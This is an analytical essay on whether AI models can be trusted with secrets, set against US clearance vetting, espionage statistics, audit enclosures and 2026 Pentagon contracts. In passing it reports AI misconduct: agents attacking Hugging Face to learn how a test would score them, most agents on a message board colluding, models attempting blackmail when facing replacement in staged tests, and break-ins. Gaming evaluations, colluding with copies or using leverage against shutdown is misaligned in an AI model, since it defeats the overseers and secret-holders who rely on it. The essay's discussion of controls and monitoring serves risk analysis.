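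Some conflicts are simple to resolve. A developer can give each version of a model an arbitrary identification number, so the examiner can check that customers got the version it examined without learning how the model works. For harder conflicts, Bucknall and colleagues explore cryptography and secure hardware. With secure hardware, the developer could send an encrypted model into a TEE and the examiner could send encrypted test questions. The TEE would release only the agreed scores and an attestation of which model produced them.

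This would work well for a fixed test with a numerical score, but less well for an investigation, because good investigators follow up whatever surprises them. An examiner who finds a strange pattern in the model's internal activity will want to look at more of it, and each look reveals more of the developer's secrets. The two sides could put an AI auditor inside the enclosure and let it investigate freely, but they would then need a safety case for the auditor.

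## Is it too early to trust AI where people are trusted now?

Companies rarely ask for a safety case before they let a person handle secrets. The terms of a merger pass through accountants, lawyers and secretaries, any of whom could sell them to a rival. An AI would improve on that if it were more trustworthy than the people it replaced, even if it weren't perfect. Governments have the most formal systems for deciding which people to trust, so those systems make a good comparison.

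### How governments vet people

In the United States, someone who needs access to classified information fills in an application. Investigators check the applicant's background, and officials called adjudicators decide whether the person is eligible. The government is replacing periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). Computers keep checking public and official records, and findings such as signs of criminal activity prompt a closer look.

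Even with a clearance, staff are supposed to see only the secrets their work requires, a rule called need to know. Anyone who betrays a secret risks prison. In 2019, about 4.2 million people were eligible for classified information, 1.3 million of them at the Top Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022).

The US government has little evidence of how well its security clearance process works. GAO put the process on its list of high-risk programmes in 2018, partly because there were no measures of the quality of investigations. More recently, it checked 305 statistics from seven agencies and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. The officials who oversee the process said they used their data to judge progress only on speed. A careful customer would not be satisfied with an AI developer that could say how quickly its model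 passed a review but not whether the review caught bad models.

### How many cleared people turn spy

The best public figures come from a database kept by a US defence research centre. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) used it to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, such as leaking to the press. Of the 67 who began between 1990 and 2015, 37 held a clearance at the time.

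The number of cleared people changed over those 26 years. The official count for 2015 was about 4.25 million, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Using that number for the whole period gives a rough rate:

37 / (26 × 4.25 million) ≈ 1 in 3 million a year.

The rate was higher among people with Top Secret clearance, who account for 26 of the 37 offenders, or one a year among roughly 1.3 million people.

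The true rates must be higher, because the database contains only known cases. If the authorities find one spy in ten, the overall rate is 1 in 300,000. The figures also leave out people who were careless, such as an official who emails a file to the wrong address. A single spy can do enormous damage. Of the 67 recent offenders, 48 succeeded in passing on information and 12 spied for at least five years. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, reported to the Cubans for 17 years.

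Even so, these rates set a demanding standard for an AI. Suppose an AI replaces 50 analysts but needs five engineers who can read its data, so 45 fewer people can betray the secrets. If each person has a 1 in 3 million chance of becoming a spy in a year, the change reduces the risk only if the AI's chance of leaking is below 45 in 3 million, or about 1 in 67,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing this from a track record alone would take 200,000 years without a leak. If nine out of ten spies escape detection, it would still take 20,000 years. Running thousands of copies at once wouldn't shorten this much, because the copies would share the same faults.

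Careless leaks by people would make the standard easier to meet, perhaps much easier, but Herbig's data can't show by how much.

### What a background check would look for in a model

According to Herbig, a spy needs an opportunity, the idea of spying, a motive, a lack of inner restraint and weak outside controls. Vetting tries to find people who lack the motive or have the restraint, and it relies on things an AI may not have.

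An investigator who vets a 40-year-old can examine a life history with two decades of adult conduct, most of it from times when the person didn't expect anyone to check. A new model has existed for only months, and much of its good conduct was in tests it may have recognised. The nearest equivalent to a life history is the record of the model's training and internal use, which can be far more detailed than any person's file. Anthropic, for example, scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of break-ins. But customers rarely see such records, and the developer may soon replace the model they describe.

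A person's history can be misleading too. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a Top Secret clearance, had an affair with a Chinese graduate student and gave her classified information. He hid the relationship by changing her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

Investigators also understand human motives. Money was a motive for 28% of the recent offenders and divided loyalties for 22%, so it makes sense to ask about debts and foreign relatives. A model has neither, which removes some of the most common reasons for betrayal, but examiners don't know what to look for instead. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a test would score them, which no background check would have asked about. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), points out in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that nobody can trace a model's behaviour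 to particular training data or weights.

Fear of punishment may have no equivalent in an AI. The sentences in Herbig's cases ranged from probation to life in prison, but nobody knows whether a threat of deletion would deter a model. It could backfire, since models that faced replacement in Anthropic's staged tests sometimes tried blackmail. Courts can punish the developer, which gives the company a reason to be careful but doesn't give the model one. Punishment also removes the offender, which is easier with an AI because an operator that learns of a betrayal can withdraw every copy it runs on the same day.

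Independent colleagues are another safeguard against human spies. A spy has to hide from the people in the same office, and trying to recruit one of them is dangerous. This protection is far from complete. A friend or relative recruited 11 of the 27 recent offenders who were recruits, and Marta Velazquez, a friend from graduate school, recruited Montes. But no spy who approached 500 colleagues would expect more than 90% of them to join in, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did. A second copy of a model is therefore a much weaker check on the first than a second person would be.

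AI compares best with people on need to know. An operator can give a model a single file and clear its context an hour later, whereas people remember secrets long after they lose access to them. Herbig lists 62 offenders, from all periods, who held no clearance when they began offending. Ten of them relied on their own memory of classified information, including Ronald Pelton, who was sentenced to life in prison.

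### The arguments for waiting

Waiting a year before using an AI leaves a company free to use it later, which matters because a leak can't be undone. Waiting is especially attractive if the evidence is improving. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would leak a $50 million secret this year, and that better tests next year would reveal the problem. Waiting avoids an expected loss of $2.5 million, so the company should wait if using the model this year would save $500,000.

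The best reply is that people's leaks are irreversible too, and people go on handling the secret while the company waits. What matters is the difference between the two risks. Let *p*_A be the chance that the AI leaks the secret in a year, *p*_H the chance that the staff it replaces would, *B* the yearly saving and *L* the cost of a leak. Using the AI makes financial sense if

*p*_A − *p*_H < *B*/*L*.

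In the example, *B*/*L* is 1%. An AI with a 5% chance of leaking is worth using if the staff's chance is 4.5%, but not if it is 1%. This reply works for commercial secrets whose owner bears the whole loss. It is much less persuasive for a list of informants, because no saving would make up for their deaths.

Shared faults are a stronger reason to wait. Suppose 1,000 people each hold one secret, and each has a 0.1% chance of betraying it in a year. On average, one secret leaks a year. If a single model holds all 1,000 secrets and has a 0.1% chance each year of a flaw that leaks them all, the average is the same, but any leak exposes every secret at once.

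| Who holds the 1,000 secrets | Average loss a year | Chance of losing 10 or more in a year | Secrets lost to one betrayal or flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent people | 1 | about 1 in 9 million | 1 |
| One model | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four unrelated models with 250 each | 1 | about 1 in 250 | 250 |

A society can cope with a steady trickle of leaks more easily than with the sudden exposure of every merger, medical file and legal dispute in the country. Defenders of AI can reply that developers can also repair every copy at once, whereas an agency can't correct a weakness in all its staff overnight. That is an advantage if the developer finds the flaw before an attacker does.

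Using several models also helps, though less than it may seem. As the table shows, dividing the secrets among four models makes each disaster smaller but raises the chance of having at least one. The models may also share weaknesses, since attacks that beat one often beat others. And if a company shows every secret to all four models to check one another's work, any of the four could leak them.

Another argument for waiting is that AI is improving faster than the means of checking it. Human abilities change little from one generation to the next, so a vetting method that worked in 1990 still has some value, but a new AI model may be able to do things that nobody considered when designing its restrictions. In September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others, warning that AI could soon speed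 up its own development. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports that Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the Hugging Face agents' records "super, super unreliable".

But a company doesn't have to give its secrets to the newest model. If an older one can judge a merger well enough, testers can spend years studying it. A strict limit on the output also works however capable the model is. And AI can help with checking, for example by finding flaws in the software that confines a model. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for jobs that need both the newest models and a lot of freedom. Even for simple jobs, using an older model doesn't remove all the risk, because thieves can use newer models to attack it.

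Finally, a custodian of many secrets attracts attack. If 1,000 companies each keep a secret worth $1 million, a thief has little reason to spend more than $1 million on any one of them. If a single AI service holds them all, a thief could justify spending hundreds of millions. The service can pool its customers' money and build a better defence than any of them could afford alone, as banks do with vaults. It could also hold very little at any one time. If it handles 1,000 secrets a year, spends an hour on each and then really erases it, the average number it holds at any moment is

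1,000 × 1 hour / 8,760 hours ≈ 0.11.

Erasing the data means that someone who broke in briefly would usually find nothing. But this defence also depends on detecting break-ins quickly, because an intruder who went unnoticed for a year would still get everything.

### The case for going ahead

Rates of human betrayal are a poor argument for replacing cleared staff with AI in general, because known spies are rare and an AI's leak rate is hard to establish. The argument is stronger where the alternative to using an AI is showing a secret to strangers. Suppose ten inspectors visit a rival's laboratory, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing on what they see. The chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the leak could include everything that inspector remembers. A sealed model that can output only one word might give a wrong verdict, but it can't pass on a description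 of the laboratory.

Requiring proof of the model's good character for a task this narrow would block a useful system over a danger that the output limit already addresses.

Refusing to use AI intermediaries can also do irreversible harm. If two states would limit a dangerous weapon but can't let each other's inspectors see it, both may go on building it while they wait for a trustworthy AI inspector. This argument holds only if the inspector would work and both states would accept its verdict, and neither has been established yet. Wrongly assuring a state that its rival was complying could be worse than having no agreement.

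A more practical worry is that narrow tasks may not stay narrow. An anonymous US official interviewed for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. The official also complained that GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform for unclassified work, couldn't be connected to an inbox or used to build agents. Those restrictions protect secrets, but they are also the first ones a busy user wants to remove.

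### Governments and companies aren't waiting

The US military already uses commercial AI models on classified systems as well as on GenAI.mil. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that the military added OpenAI's and xAI's models to GenAI.mil in August 2026, with approval for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. OpenAI's product first went through months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

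OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the conditions the company set in February for classified work. The military can use only models that run in the cloud, behind safety software that OpenAI controls and can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. The contract rules out deliberate domestic surveillance and puts limits on using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

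These conditions mostly govern what the military may do with the model, and offer much less assurance that the model will keep the military's secrets. The cleared engineers help with supervision, but they are also additional people who might see a secret, so the arrangement still depends partly on vetting people.

Anthropic wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, according to its technology chief, Emil Michael. The heaviest penalty in this dispute was therefore unrelated to whether a model could keep a secret. The two sides went to court, and in October a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the federal appeals court in Washington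 to reconsider its decision in the case (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*).

Michael also told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He was concerned that the model might fall behind its rivals, but having several suppliers also reduces the danger of a shared fault. The Pentagon also wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records obtained by Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. This may increase the danger from insiders, because a spy with the same login as an honest officer may rarely be refused either.

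The Pentagon also plans to let AI help decide what counts as a secret. An October memo ordered a small trial of ACME, an Air Force system, within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). Specially designated officials have made these decisions until now, and the military says their methods produce many errors and too much secrecy. The military also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

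Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce such errors. He also warned that an AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from documents that are harmless on their own. A complete register of what the Pentagon considers secret would be a valuable target even if it contained none of the secrets.

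Nadella says companies should use advanced models now but treat them as insider risks, like any powerful employee who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He advises them to assume from the start that a model is compromised. The controls on what it can see and do should be outside the model, every important action should leave a record that the model can't alter, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. No model should be solely responsible for an important outcome or check its own work. He also warns against having one opaque model watch another, which he calls "nested black boxes".

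This advice is sound, though it also suits Microsoft's business of selling software that controls access to company data. It keeps the safeguards used with people that also work for an AI, such as need to know and outside supervision, and doesn't depend on the model's motives or fear of punishment. Two of the rules are harder to apply to secrets than to other work. A full record of a model's actions may contain the secrets it handled, so the record needs guarding too. And an emergency brake can stop a model partway through deleting a thousand files, but a model can leak a secret in a single message, which the brake can't undo.

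Chan and Manning are more worried about the AI companies themselves. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Chan said at a September briefing, according to Gioino. Chan also said that models inside the companies often hadn't gone through much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, though he didn't name one. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off during their break-ins.

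Their warning matters for secrets because the most capable models handle some of the most serious ones before the models are released to the public, as happened with December's cryptography findings. Outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' word for how well the models and the findings are guarded.
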